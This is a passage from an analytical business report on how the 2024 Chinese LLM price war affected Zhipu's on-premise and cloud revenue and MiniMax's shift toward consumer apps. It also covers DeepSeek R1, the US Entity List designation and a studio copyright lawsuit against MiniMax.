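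Prices fell by 80% to 100% for the best-documented light and general-purpose models. Flagship prices fell later and by widely varying amounts. No single average is well supported, and the 92% figure is best treated as a rough estimate of the cuts to models that providers chose to discount.

### What the cuts did to a customer's bill

A company using 1 billion tokens a month for customer service would have paid RMB5,000 ($700) a month for GLM-3-Turbo before 11 May and RMB1,000 ($140) afterwards. To earn the old RMB5,000, Zhipu would have to process 5 billion tokens a month, either because this customer used more or because four others like it signed up. After a price cut of *x*, a provider needs 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times the volume to keep the same revenue. A 92% cut requires 12.5 times as many tokens, Alibaba's 97.5% cut requires 40 times as many, and a free model can't recover the lost revenue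 at any volume.

The same company on GLM-4 would have paid RMB100,000 ($14,000) in both April and late May. But if it decided the light model was good enough and switched, its bill would fall by 99%, and Zhipu would lose RMB99,000 a month in revenue without cutting GLM-4's price. KrASIA reports that expensive models were becoming less attractive to customers for this reason.

Zhipu's token volume suggests that its flagship price mattered little. In June 2024 the company was processing more than 40 billion tokens a day, according to Dong. A year of that volume would have been worth about RMB1.5 billion ($200 million) at GLM-4's list price, nearly twelve times Zhipu's entire 2023 revenue. At RMB1 per million tokens, it would have been worth about RMB15 million ($2 million), not far above the RMB11.9 million that the cloud segment earned in 2023. Most of those tokens must have been cheap, free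 or used by Zhipu's own chatbot. New customers on its platform were receiving 25 million free tokens.

In a research note of 6 August, *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, Gartner (2024) expected the price cuts to have a very limited short-term effect on companies buying the models. Its reasons were that these companies had few options for deploying the models, most were at an early stage of adopting the technology, and their existing cost structures were slow to adapt. Gartner advised clients to look at the cost of a whole project, of which the token price is only one part.

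Gartner expected falling prices and the flexibility of the cloud to draw companies away from on-premise installations in the longer term. By the common account, cheap APIs pushed Zhipu into the on-premise business, but if Gartner was right, they would eventually take customers away from that business.

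## Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025: on-premise contracts and vanishing API profit

In the twelve months to June 2025, Zhipu's on-premise contracts brought in RMB398.9 million ($56 million) and its cloud customers RMB59.5 million ($8 million). The cloud business, which covers API access and subscriptions, made a small gross loss, so all of Zhipu's gross profit came from on-premise contracts. Gartner had expected cheap APIs to draw companies away from on-premise installations in the longer term, but by mid-2025 this had not happened at Zhipu.

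This looks like the outcome the common account describes. Whether falling API prices caused the imbalance depends on when it arose, which is easy to misread because of how Zhipu books on-premise revenue.

### How an on-premise contract works

Zhipu's 123 on-premise customers paid an average of about RMB2.1 million ($300,000) each in 2024. Its 5,457 institutional cloud customers paid an average of less than RMB9,000 ($1,260) each. The largest customer brought in about RMB59 million, more than the entire cloud business.

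Internet and technology companies spend more with Zhipu than ministries, state banks and telecom operators do. Most descriptions present government bodies and state banks or telecom operators as the typical buyers, and these customers do matter a great deal to Zhipu.

| On-premise revenue by type of customer | 2023 | 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and technology | RMB76.2 million (68%) | RMB131.0 million (50%) | RMB181.3 million (45%) |
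| Public services | RMB10.3 million (9%) | RMB58.0 million (22%) | RMB104.8 million (26%) |
| Telecommunications | RMB21.7 million (19%) | RMB42.7 million (16%) | RMB51.0 million (13%) |
| Finance, manufacturing and energy | RMB0.9 million (1%) | RMB26.6 million (10%) | RMB45.2 million (11%) |
| Consumer electronics and others | RMB3.5 million (3%) | RMB5.7 million (2%) | RMB16.6 million (4%) |

The falling share of on-premise revenue from internet and technology companies is only thin evidence that the price war affected Zhipu's installations, although such companies can presumably switch to an API more easily than a ministry can. They still spent 72% more on installations in 2024 than in 2023, and their share fell because public bodies increased their spending more than fivefold. Public bodies had also made up 36% of on-premise revenue in 2022, so 2023 may have been a poor year for government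 orders.

Zhipu begins a contract by discussing with the customer what the model should do and what data the work requires. It assesses the quantity and quality of the data and the rules that govern it, then proposes a model of suitable size. It adapts the model to the customer's field, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on relevant examples. For a Chinese conglomerate with a banking arm, Zhipu built a model that answers questions from the bank's departments about new financial regulations. Zhipu says the model automates more than half of that work.

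The customer then gets the adapted model, installed at a site it chooses, and on-site help from Zhipu's engineers. Zhipu charges a package price, either once or every year. The price depends on the type and size of the models, the computing resources in the package and the cost of installation.

The customer normally provides the computers, though some packages include computing resources and Zhipu's hardware partners can supply servers. According to the broker KGI (2026), a company that runs its own model faces a high initial hardware bill and needs a team of specialist engineers, but pays no token fees. Zhipu pays for the computing power it uses to adapt a model before delivery. This came to at least RMB6.6 million in the first half of 2025, about a tenth of the cost of its on-premise work.

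Zhipu books the revenue when the customer accepts the system. It then owes repairs under a warranty, and some customers hold back part of the fee until the warranty ends.

Suppose a bank signs an RMB2 million contract in February and accepts the finished system in October. Zhipu records no revenue until October and carries its spending on the project as an asset. It then records the whole RMB2 million at once, together with the costs. An API customer who spent RMB2 million evenly over the same year would add RMB1 million to revenue in each half.

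Zhipu earned 90% of its 2024 on-premise revenue in the second half of the year. It does not explain why, but public bodies and state companies in China often settle their budgets in the spring and want projects finished by the end of the year, which would produce this pattern. One or two very large contracts could also explain it. In 2025 the second-half share was 70%, based on Stockopedia's figure of RMB533.9 million for full-year on-premise revenue. The June 2025 accounts had already suggested a stronger second half, because they showed RMB70.0 million tied up in unfinished contracts, slightly more than the RMB66.2 million cost of all the on-premise work Zhipu booked in the first half.

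### Three half-years

Zhipu reported results for the first half of 2024, the full year 2024 and the first half of 2025. Subtracting the first-half 2024 figures from the full-year figures gives those for the second half of 2024.

| | First half 2024 | Second half 2024 | First half 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-premise revenue | RMB26.8 million | RMB237.1 million | RMB161.8 million |
| Cloud revenue | RMB18.1 million | RMB30.4 million | RMB29.1 million |
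| Cloud share of revenue | 40.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| On-premise gross margin | 62.6% | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Cloud gross margin | 28.6% | −11.7% | −0.4% |

Zhipu's on-premise revenue was unusually low in the first half of 2024. Customers accepted only RMB26.8 million of on-premise work, less than a quarter of what Zhipu had booked in the whole of 2023. By the first half of 2025, the year after the price cuts, on-premise revenue had risen sixfold and its share of the total had gone from 60% to 85%. These increases support the common account less strongly than they appear to, because the 60% share mostly reflects the timing of deliveries, and the 85% share was lower than the share for 2023.

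Cloud revenue was 61% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, which Zhipu attributed to more customers and more uses for its models. But all of that growth had come by the end of 2024, and cloud revenue then fell 4% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Consecutive halves are a fair comparison here because Zhipu books cloud revenue as customers use the service, or evenly over a subscription.

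Zhipu's cloud revenue stalled while use of its models soared. The company reported an average of 0.2 trillion tokens a day in December 2024 and 4.6 trillion a day in June 2025. Its cloud segment brought in about RMB4.9 million a month in the first half of 2025. At June's volume, that is less than RMB0.04 (half a US cent) per million tokens, when even the light GLM-3-Turbo had a list price of RMB1. June was probably much busier than the months before it, so the true average for the half-year was higher. But even at ten times that figure, customers cannot have paid list prices for most of the tokens. Much of the gap is probably due to Zhipu's chatbot and mobile apps, which are largely free to use.

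### Where the API profit went

Zhipu blamed the 2023 fall in its cloud margin, to 31.0%, on intense competition over API prices and its own decision to charge less to win customers. (It also said cloud gross profit had fallen that year, but its accounts show a rise from RMB2.0 million to RMB3.7 million.) It gave much the same explanation for the 3.4% margin in 2024 and the −0.4% margin in the first half of 2025, saying it had lowered its prices as market prices fell, to gain market share.

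The cloud business's 3.4% gross margin for 2024 combines two very different halves. In the first half, most of which came before the May price cuts, the margin was 28.6%, close to the 2023 level. In the second half it was −11.7%, a gross loss of RMB3.6 million. This drop is the clearest sign of the price collapse in Zhipu's accounts. Zhang Peng claimed in June 2024 that Zhipu could join the price war "without losing money", but this did not hold for the cloud business over the following six months.

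The margin fell less than the price cuts might suggest. For every yuan of direct cost, the cloud business brought in RMB1.40 of revenue in the first half of 2024, RMB0.90 in the second half and RMB1.00 in the first half of 2025. If Zhipu had cut all its prices by 80%, as it did for GLM-3-Turbo, and its costs per token had stayed the same, the RMB1.40 would have fallen to RMB0.28. Inference probably became much cheaper for Zhipu, and a good part of its cloud revenue probably came from products with smaller price cuts. GLM-4 still cost RMB100 per million tokens in late May 2024.

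Zhipu may have had higher running costs than DeepSeek during this period. It released GLM-4.5, which it describes as its first mixture-of-experts model, in July 2025, more than a year after DeepSeek-V2. Until then, it was matching rivals' prices without the savings from that design. How much this mattered is unclear, because a small dense model can also be cheap to run.

The reported margins could be too high. Zhipu books the computing power it uses for sales and promotion as a marketing expense. This expense rose from RMB2.3 million in the first half of 2024 to RMB10.6 million in the second half and RMB20.6 million in the first half of 2025. Free API trials would be an obvious use of this computing power. If all of it had served cloud users, and Zhipu had counted it as a cost of the cloud business, the cloud margin in the first half of 2025 would have been about −71%. That is the worst case,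 so the true margin must lie between it and the reported one.

On-premise margins held up much better. They rose to 68.2% in 2023, which Zhipu attributed to more sophisticated and complex services, and slipped only to 66.0% in 2024. Zhipu says large companies and public bodies with strict security requirements are often willing to pay more for a dedicated system and on-site support. In the first half of 2025 the margin was 59.1%, down from 62.6% a year earlier. Zhipu called this relatively stable, although it was the lowest figure since 2022.

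The lost API profit was small compared with Zhipu's other costs. If the cloud business had kept its 28.6% margin in the year to June 2025, it would have made a gross profit of RMB17.0 million instead of a gross loss of RMB3.7 million. The difference is less than 1% of the company's adjusted net loss of about RMB3.2 billion ($450 million) over the same twelve months. Zhipu was losing money because it spent heavily on research, mostly on computing power. Higher API prices would have made almost no difference to that loss unless sales had also been far higher.

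### Did the price collapse push Zhipu towards on-premise work?

Zhipu already relied on on-premise contracts before the 2024 price cuts, so the cuts did not simply push it into them. That year, the contracts' share of revenue fell from 90.4% to 84.5%, while cloud revenue quadrupled for the second year running.

The evidence better supports a more modest version of the claim, that cheap APIs may have kept Zhipu dependent on on-premise contracts for longer. Twelve-month totals test this best because each contains one first half and one second half. The on-premise share rose from 84.5% in calendar 2024 to 87.0% in the year to June 2025. The shift towards cloud sales had therefore stopped and slightly reversed, as would be expected if the price collapse was holding the cloud business back.

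A rough estimate of the effect assumes that cloud revenue, which grew by 68% between the first and second halves of 2024, grew by 68% again in the first half of 2025. It would then have reached RMB51 million, or 24% of that half's revenue instead of 15%. This assumption is generous, since some of the growth in late 2024 probably came from customers attracted by the lower prices. Even so, on-premise work would have supplied three-quarters of Zhipu's revenue.

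Zhipu kept pursuing the API business even though the price collapse gave it a reason to retreat. Its gross margin on cloud revenue fell from 29% in the first half of 2024 to zero a year later, while its on-premise margin fell only from 63% to 59%. Yet Zhipu kept cutting API prices to gain market share, and it told investors that it was directing resources and effort towards cloud-based deployment. In 2024 it also spent RMB237.5 million on advertising and marketing, nearly five times its cloud revenue. It had only 123 on-premise customers, which suggests that the spending was not aimed at them alone.

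In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Zhipu called on-premise deployment the "natural starting point" for companies adopting large models and gave two reasons. Early models could not complete a whole task alone, so customers bought them as tools that someone had to customise and connect to existing systems. Many customers also needed to keep their data secure, comply with regulations and control the technology themselves. Zhipu did not mention API prices as a reason.

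This explanation fits the order of events better than the common account. The on-premise share was highest in 2022, when the models were weakest, and the point about data security agrees with ChinaTalk's reading of the listing documents. But Zhipu wrote this explanation in August 2026, after API sales had become its main business, and it had an interest in presenting its history as a planned progression. Weak models and security rules can also explain why Zhipu started on-premise, but not why its cloud revenue stopped growing in early 2025 while token use multiplied. Low prices are probably part of the reason, and Zhipu had blamed them for the fall in its cloud margin.

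### January 2025: the Entity List and a free rival

Two events in January 2025 make the figures for the following half-year harder to interpret. The first was on 16 January, when the US government added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which bars organisations from buying certain goods, software and technology without a US licence. The US Commerce Department said Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said this had no factual basis.

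Zhipu told investors that the decision had no material effect, because it had not relied on any products covered by the US rules between 2022 and June 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the spending figures show no sudden shortage. Zhipu paid RMB1.15 billion ($160 million) for outside computing power for research in the first half of 2025, 90% more than a year earlier. Some harm is still possible, since part of the increase could reflect higher prices or less efficient chips. The list restricts what Zhipu can buy but does not stop foreigners from buying its services, and Zhipu reported a little on-premise revenue from the United States in the same half-year.

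On 20 January, four days after the Entity List decision, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, and published its weights under a licence that allows free commercial use. Unlike the price cuts of May 2024, R1 competed with Zhipu's on-premise business. Security rules had sheltered that business from cheap APIs, because a bank that would not send its data to an outside cloud had little use for one. But the same bank could download R1 and run it on its own servers.

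A customer that installs a model with free weights still has to pay for computers and engineers, and may want someone to adapt the model to its work. R1 therefore mainly threatened the part of the price that pays for the model itself. In the earlier example, Zhipu spends RMB400,000 on engineers for an RMB1 million contract. A software contractor with the same engineering costs could install R1 for RMB600,000 and keep a third of that as gross profit. Zhipu could match that price and earn the same margin, but unlike the contractor, it would also have to pay to develop its own models. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent RMB1.59 billion on research and development and made RMB95.5 million in gross profit from on-premise contracts.

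Most of the on-premise business was exposed to this kind of competition. According to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, general-purpose models for companies brought Zhipu RMB147.6 million in the first half of 2025, 91% of its on-premise revenue. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and are harder to replace with a downloaded model, brought in RMB13.7 million.

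State organisations, the kind of customers Zhipu sells to, quickly adopted DeepSeek's models. By early February 2025 the three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, had added them to their services. Later that month the Futian district government in Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek to help with its paperwork. But adopting DeepSeek did not necessarily mean dropping Zhipu, because a large organisation can run several models for different jobs, and a telecom operator may offer customers a choice of models in its cloud.

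Zhipu's sales do not show customers leaving in large numbers. Telecom companies spent RMB51.0 million on its installations in the year to June 2025, up from RMB42.7 million in 2024, and spending by public bodies rose by 81% between the same two periods. Spending by internet and technology companies, which are probably the best able to install R1 themselves, grew by 38%. The gap between public bodies and technology companies fits the idea that R1 hurt most where customers had their own engineers, but public-sector demand was already growing faster before R1 came out.

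The fall in the on-premise margin, from 62.6% in the first half of 2024 to 59.1% in the first half of 2025, is also ambiguous. Customers could have been using R1 to bargain for lower prices, but the fall could equally reflect the cost of entering new markets or a different mix of projects. Zhipu's explanation does not mention DeepSeek. On-premise revenue also reacts slowly, since some of the systems customers accepted in early 2025 must have come from contracts signed before R1 existed.

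Zhipu responded in part by offering models that need less hardware. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes in a typical server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. In April 2025 Zhipu released the weights of GLM-Z1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which would fit on one such chip at the same precision. Zhipu said the model could also run on a single consumer graphics chip, which would suit a hospital or local office that wanted a private model but had little money for servers.

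Zhipu says that another of its 32-billion-parameter models performs about as well as rival models with 671 billion parameters, the size of R1, and cuts computing costs "by 20 times". That figure may come from the ratio of the two sizes, which is about 21. But R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so both models do a similar amount of arithmetic per token. The smaller model's main advantage is that it needs less memory, which matters most to a customer with light traffic. DeepSeek had also published smaller versions of R1, including one with 32 billion parameters, so Zhipu was competing with free models at this size as well.

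Zhipu had been publishing model weights since 2022, and by June 2025 it had released more than 50 models, which developers had downloaded over 45 million times. R1 probably made it harder to keep the best ones private. In July 2025 Zhipu published the weights of its flagship, GLM-4.5, on the day the model launched. This helped Zhipu reach developers, but it also let capable customers install its best model without paying. Zhipu could still charge for adaptation, installation and support, and for access to models in the cloud.

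Zhipu also found on-premise customers abroad. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore paid it RMB1.1 million in 2024 and RMB17.9 million ($2.5 million) in the first half of 2025, when they made up 11% of on-premise revenue. Zhipu was already helping to build national and city AI platforms in China and Southeast Asia, and governments that want a model under their own control are natural customers for an installed system. The overseas revenue began in the second half of 2024, before R1, so the expansion cannot have been purely a response to that model.

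If R1 did damage Zhipu's on-premise business, most of the damage came later. On-premise revenue grew by 134% in 2024 and doubled in 2025. Sales of general-purpose models to companies then fell by 55% year on year in the first half of 2026. Zhipu says it chose to scale back this licensing business as API sales grew rapidly. Free models of similar quality would have given it a further reason, but its accounts don't show how much each reason mattered.

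## MiniMax, 2024 to September 2025: consumer apps and overseas customers

MiniMax's business changed far more than Zhipu's over the same period. The share of revenue from its own apps rose from 21.9% in 2023 to 71.4% in 2024, and was 71.1% in the first nine months of 2025. Mainland China's share of revenue fell from 80.8% to 30.2% and then to 26.9%. If falling API prices forced either company to pivot, it was more likely MiniMax.

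MiniMax's API business still grew in 2024, with revenue from the Open Platform and related enterprise services more than tripling. App revenue rose to almost 29 times its 2023 level.

| Revenue, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye, advertising | – | 14.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Talkie and Xingye, subscriptions and credits | 0.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
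| Hailuo AI (video) | – | 2.3 | – | 17.5 |
| Other apps | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 2.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Total | 3.5 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 53.4 |
| Apps, share of revenue | 21.9% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Mainland China, share of revenue | 80.8% | 30.2% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Advertising in Talkie and Xingye, MiniMax's two companion apps, brought in no revenue in 2023 but 47.8% of the company's revenue in 2024. It accounted for more than half of the revenue MiniMax added that year. Without advertising, the Open Platform would still have been the larger business, with 55% of the remaining revenue. In 2025, most of the growth came from Hailuo AI, which makes short videos from written prompts.

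### How Talkie and Xingye earn money

Most Talkie and Xingye users pay nothing. MiniMax sells advertising space in the apps through a mediation platform, which typically offers each space to several advertising networks and takes the best bid. In 2024 the two apps averaged 14.7 million monthly users, and advertising brought in about 8 cents per user per month.

MiniMax's largest customer paid it $9.4 million in 2024, more than the whole Open Platform earned. That customer was therefore almost certainly an advertising intermediary, and it would have supplied nearly two-thirds of the advertising revenue. MiniMax, which had earlier depended on a few API customers, now relied on a single buyer of advertising space.

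About 585,500 people paid for subscriptions or credits in 2024, an average of $8.30 each over the year.

Talkie and Xingye grew more slowly in 2025. Their revenue in the first nine months was 39% higher than a year earlier, but they had 62% more monthly users, so revenue per user fell. Advertising income dropped from 8.9 to 6.2 cents per user per month. MiniMax does not explain the drop, but the new users may have lived in countries where advertisers pay less, or the apps may have shown fewer ads. Subscription revenue more than doubled to $6.6 million, and by September 2025 it was an important second source of income for the two apps.

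### How Hailuo AI earns money

MiniMax released Hailuo AI in the third quarter of 2024 and sells it through an ad-free website and app. Subscriptions made up 81% of Hailuo AI's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and credits made up the rest. The table compares what paying users spent on each product. The last column, calculated from MiniMax's figures, is revenue from subscriptions and credits, excluding advertising, divided by the number of people who paid at least once.

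| | Average monthly users | Paying users in the period | Spending per paying user (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye, 2023 | 2.9 million | 119,700 | $6.33 |
| Talkie and Xingye, 2024 | 14.7 million | 585,500 | $8.30 |
| Talkie and Xingye, Jan–Sep 2024 | 12.4 million | 489,100 | $7.42 |
| Talkie and Xingye, Jan–Sep 2025 | 20.1 million | 1,390,400 | $5.44 |
| Hailuo AI, 2024 | 2.2 million | 64,800 | $36.22 |
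| Hailuo AI, Jan–Sep 2025 | 5.6 million | 311,100 | $56.14 |

The user numbers are approximate because MiniMax counts devices and accounts, and one person may have several. Hailuo's 2024 row covers only a few months of sales, so its rise to $56.14 partly reflects a longer period. But in 2025 a paying Hailuo user spent about ten times as much as a paying Talkie or Xingye user, a gap too large to result from the way MiniMax counts users. Hailuo had just over a quarter of the companion apps' monthly users but earned almost as much.

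This is probably partly because some people use Hailuo for work. MiniMax says content creators and advertisers use its video model, and for them a subscription is a business expense that replaces some filming or editing. Talkie's users are paying for entertainment, and the app competes with plenty of free alternatives.

Two newer apps remained small. MiniMax Audio, which turns text into speech, earned $1.05 million in the first nine months of 2025. An app called MiniMax, which uses an AI agent to do research, write code and prepare documents, earned $0.76 million. It had only 10,300 paying users, though they spent about $73 each, more than Hailuo's paying users.

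### Where the overseas revenue came from

The fall in mainland China's share of revenue in 2024 makes MiniMax's paying customers look more international than they had become. Singapore, with about six million people, was the largest market that year, accounting for $11.5 million or 37.5% of revenue. MiniMax says it assigns app revenue by the user's billing address and Open Platform revenue by the customer's place of incorporation.

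Singapore accounted for $7.7 million of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2024, more than users there can have paid. App users worldwide paid $3.6 million over those months, and the Open Platform earned only $0.1 million overseas. At least $3.9 million of the Singapore revenue must therefore have been advertising income, and probably nearly all of it was. Most likely, an advertising intermediary paid MiniMax from Singapore for ads shown in other countries. Excluding Singapore raises mainland China's share of 2024 revenue from 30% to 48%.

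Overseas revenue was spread more widely in 2025. In the first nine months, revenue from the United States nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, to $10.9 million, and revenue from countries other than China, Singapore and the United States rose sevenfold, to $15.1 million. Singapore's share fell to 24.3%. Hailuo probably accounts for much of this growth, since its revenue rose from zero to $17.5 million between the same two periods.

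MiniMax was also earning more from Chinese consumers. The Open Platform's overseas figures can be used to estimate how much of the mainland revenue came from apps.

| Revenue, $ million (calculated) | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Platform, mainland China | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Open Platform, overseas | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Apps, mainland China | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Apps, overseas | 12.6 | 31.2 |

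App revenue from mainland China rose about sevenfold, and its share of all app revenue went from 7% to 18%, which suggests that MiniMax did not simply leave the Chinese market. The Open Platform's mainland revenue grew by only 31%, while its overseas revenue went from almost nothing to half of the platform's total.

### The cost of serving users and of finding them

MiniMax buys inference from cloud companies and pays commissions to app stores and other distribution channels. Advertising and other promotion count as selling expenses, so they do not affect the gross margin.

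| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $4.1 million | $26.0 million | $18.4 million | $38.0 million |
| Commissions | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Promotion | $22.0 million | $84.9 million | $52.1 million | $36.2 million |
| Apps, gross margin | −380.2% | −8.1% | −23.5% | 4.7% |
| Open Platform and enterprise, gross margin | 75.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

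In the first nine months of 2025, commissions came to only about 9% of what users paid for subscriptions and credits. App stores usually charge between 15% and 30%, so many users, especially of Hailuo, probably paid on the web.

MiniMax attributes the better app margin to smarter models, more efficient inference and new paid features. The new sources of income seem to have mattered most. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, revenue per monthly user rose from 10.3 to 15.3 cents per month, while the direct cost rose from 12.7 to 14.6 cents, so the apps moved from a gross loss to a small gross profit. Inference may still have become more efficient despite the higher cost per user, because the 2025 figures include many more videos, which take far more computing power than chats.

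The margin may even have been higher in late 2024. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year figures gives an app margin of about 17% for the last quarter, which includes the holiday season, when advertisers tend to spend more. Hailuo made up 28% of app revenue in that quarter, compared with 46% in the first nine months of 2025, when the margin was 4.7%. Video may therefore be less profitable than companionship, though MiniMax does not publish a margin for each app.

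Attracting users cost MiniMax much more than serving them. Selling expenses reached $87.0 million in 2024, or $2.85 for every dollar of revenue, and nearly all of that was promotion. MiniMax says it was early in its business and testing different ways to attract users. It spent about 81 cents on promotion for each new app user, while the apps earned 21 cents per new user that year, before inference costs.

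MiniMax's spending on promotion peaked at $32.7 million in the last quarter of 2024. In 2025 the company cut it to an average of $12.1 million a quarter, 63% less. It said it would now rely on people finding its products without paid promotion, and that better models had made this possible.

That explanation fits Hailuo, which gained 36.6 million new users in the first nine months of 2025 despite the cut. It fits the companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, less well. They kept most of their audience when the promotion ended but stopped growing. They gained 51.0 million new users, down from 55.1 million a year earlier, and their monthly audience fell from roughly 21.6 million in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of 20.1 million.

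### Why the Open Platform's margin stayed high

Zhipu's cloud business made a gross loss in the second half of 2024 and roughly broke even in the first half of 2025. MiniMax was selling models in the same price war, yet its Open Platform and enterprise line kept a gross margin above 60% throughout, partly because this line includes much more than text sold by the token.

Some of MiniMax's enterprise customers pay for dedicated computing capacity, which gives them steadier performance than a shared API. Others buy a licence and run the model themselves, as Zhipu's on-premise customers do. MiniMax also sells access to speech and video models through its API, and DeepSeek's cheap text models are no substitute for these. MiniMax does not publish separate revenue figures for any of these products.

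A fairer comparison would combine Zhipu's cloud and on-premise businesses, which together had a gross margin of about 56% in 2024. MiniMax's 63.2% is still higher, but only by about 7 percentage points. The price war probably affected the two companies more similarly than their reported API margins suggest.

Falling text prices may have contributed to the drop in MiniMax's platform margin from 75.1% in 2023 to 63.2% in 2024, which meant that direct costs rose from 25 cents to 37 cents per dollar of platform revenue. The list price of output from MiniMax's flagship text model fell by 74% between the spring of 2024 and January 2025. If the company had cut all its platform prices by that much, with no savings on inference, direct costs would have risen to 96 cents per dollar of revenue. Actual costs stayed far below that, so either inference became much cheaper or a large part of the revenue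 did not depend on text prices, and probably both.

Average spending per paying platform customer also fell, from $27,020 in 2023 to $12,454 in 2024 and $6,167 in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax calls this a good sign, because it had added smaller customers to the large ones it started with. But it would have reason to give this explanation even if it had been forced to cut its prices.

The numbers are consistent with MiniMax's explanation. It had about 400 paying platform customers in the first nine months of 2024 and 2,500 a year later. If the first 400 kept spending $14,813 each, the average for the earlier period, the other 2,100 would have spent about $4,500 each. A small developer could plausibly spend that much, so average spending could have fallen without lower prices, though the numbers don't rule them out.

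### Did the price collapse push MiniMax into apps?

The fall in prices probably did not prompt MiniMax's push into consumer apps, because the company had released Glow and Talkie and was already promoting its apps heavily well before DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024. MiniMax also had the money for a larger campaign by then, since Alibaba had led a $600 million investment in the company in March 2024, according to Wikipedia's *MiniMax Group*.

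Hailuo came out after the price cuts, but MiniMax had been developing models for several kinds of media since 2022, and a competitive video model takes more than a few months to build. MiniMax earned no advertising revenue in 2023 and $9.9 million in the first nine months of 2024. It does not break those nine months into quarters, so advertising could have started before or after May.

Margins are an even bigger problem for the common account. In 2024 MiniMax's platform had a gross margin of 63%, while its apps had a gross margin of -8%, so a company trying to escape low API profits would have had little reason to choose apps. In the first nine months of 2025, the Open Platform and enterprise services supplied 86% of gross profit from 29% of revenue.

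MiniMax cut spending on promotion sharply in 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had given API sellers even more to worry about. That cut is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the common account, in which MiniMax's managers saw the price cuts, concluded that the API business had no future and moved money into apps before the platform's margin collapsed. Spending on promotion had accelerated earlier, from an average of $5.5 million a quarter in 2023 to an average of $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2024 and $32.7 million in the last. But the final jump came just after Hailuo's launch, which is enough to explain it.

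MiniMax says it has followed a "product-oriented growth approach" since it was founded. It wrote this for investors, who would prefer a planned strategy to a retreat, but its spending in 2023 supports the claim. Yan Junjie's remark about freer competition abroad is also consistent with it.

Prices may have had more influence on where the Open Platform found its customers. Its mainland revenue grew slowly after the cuts, while its overseas revenue rose sharply. Low prices at home would have given MiniMax a reason to look for developers abroad, but the new speech, video and text models it released in 2025 could have attracted them anyway.

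### How far the apps protected MiniMax

The apps could have protected MiniMax from the price collapse, even if the collapse did not push the company into apps. People choose a companion app for its characters and buy AI video for how the clips look, and they are unlikely to know what a million tokens cost. MiniMax's revenue per monthly app user rose by 49% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, an increase that an API seller would have struggled to match while several Chinese providers were cutting their API prices.

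But this protection applied to revenue more than to profit. The apps made a gross profit of $1.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, and MiniMax spent $36.2 million on promotion, mainly for the apps. After promotion costs, the apps lost about $34 million. The platform business, which was exposed to the price war, made a gross profit of $10.7 million.

The apps also faced price pressure. Advertising income per Talkie and Xingye user fell 30%, a smaller drop than the API price cuts, but MiniMax had as little control over it as Zhipu had over DeepSeek's prices. Hailuo's customers can compare its subscription with those of other video generators. In its list of risks for investors, MiniMax warns that competitors with more money and data could weaken its pricing power.

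Consumer apps bring legal risks that an API business mostly leaves to its customers. California adopted a law on AI chatbots, effective from January 2026, that includes protections for children and lets individuals sue for damages. MiniMax expected to adapt Talkie at a reasonable cost by the end of 2025, mainly by adding notices and safety features. Hailuo, the app responsible for most of the company's growth, faced a larger legal threat.

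### The film studios' lawsuit

On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. They accused it of direct copyright infringement, for creating and displaying images and videos of their characters, and of secondary infringement, for enabling and profiting from what users made. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' superheroes in its advertising. Before suing, the studios had sent MiniMax a letter demanding that it stop.

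MiniMax denies the claims. It argues that Hailuo makes a video only when a user asks for one, so the company does not itself commit the deliberate act that direct infringement requires. It also describes Hailuo as a general-purpose tool and says the vast majority of its videos have nothing to do with the studios' characters.

US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. The studios listed about 500 copyright registrations, so the maximum would be $75 million. That is nearly four times what Hailuo had earned in total by September 2025, but only about 7% of the $1.05 billion that MiniMax then had in cash, investments and unused credit. MiniMax considers such an award extremely unlikely, partly because several registrations can cover the same character. The studios could instead seek their actual losses and MiniMax's profits from the infringement.

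A court order restricting Hailuo could damage MiniMax's business more than the fine, because Hailuo brought in almost a third of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax expects that a court would at most order it to block particular characters, which it says would hardly affect demand. This expectation is reasonable for the videos that users make, but it may be too optimistic about the model itself, because the studios also object to the use of their films in training. MiniMax acknowledges that if a court found its use of training data unlawful, it might have to pay for licences, or remove the material and retrain its models at great expense.

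On 19 December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the suit because the studios had still not formally delivered the complaint to the defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. Specialists had told the studios that doing so in China and Singapore could take between eight months and two years. MiniMax listed its shares three weeks after the judge's threat.

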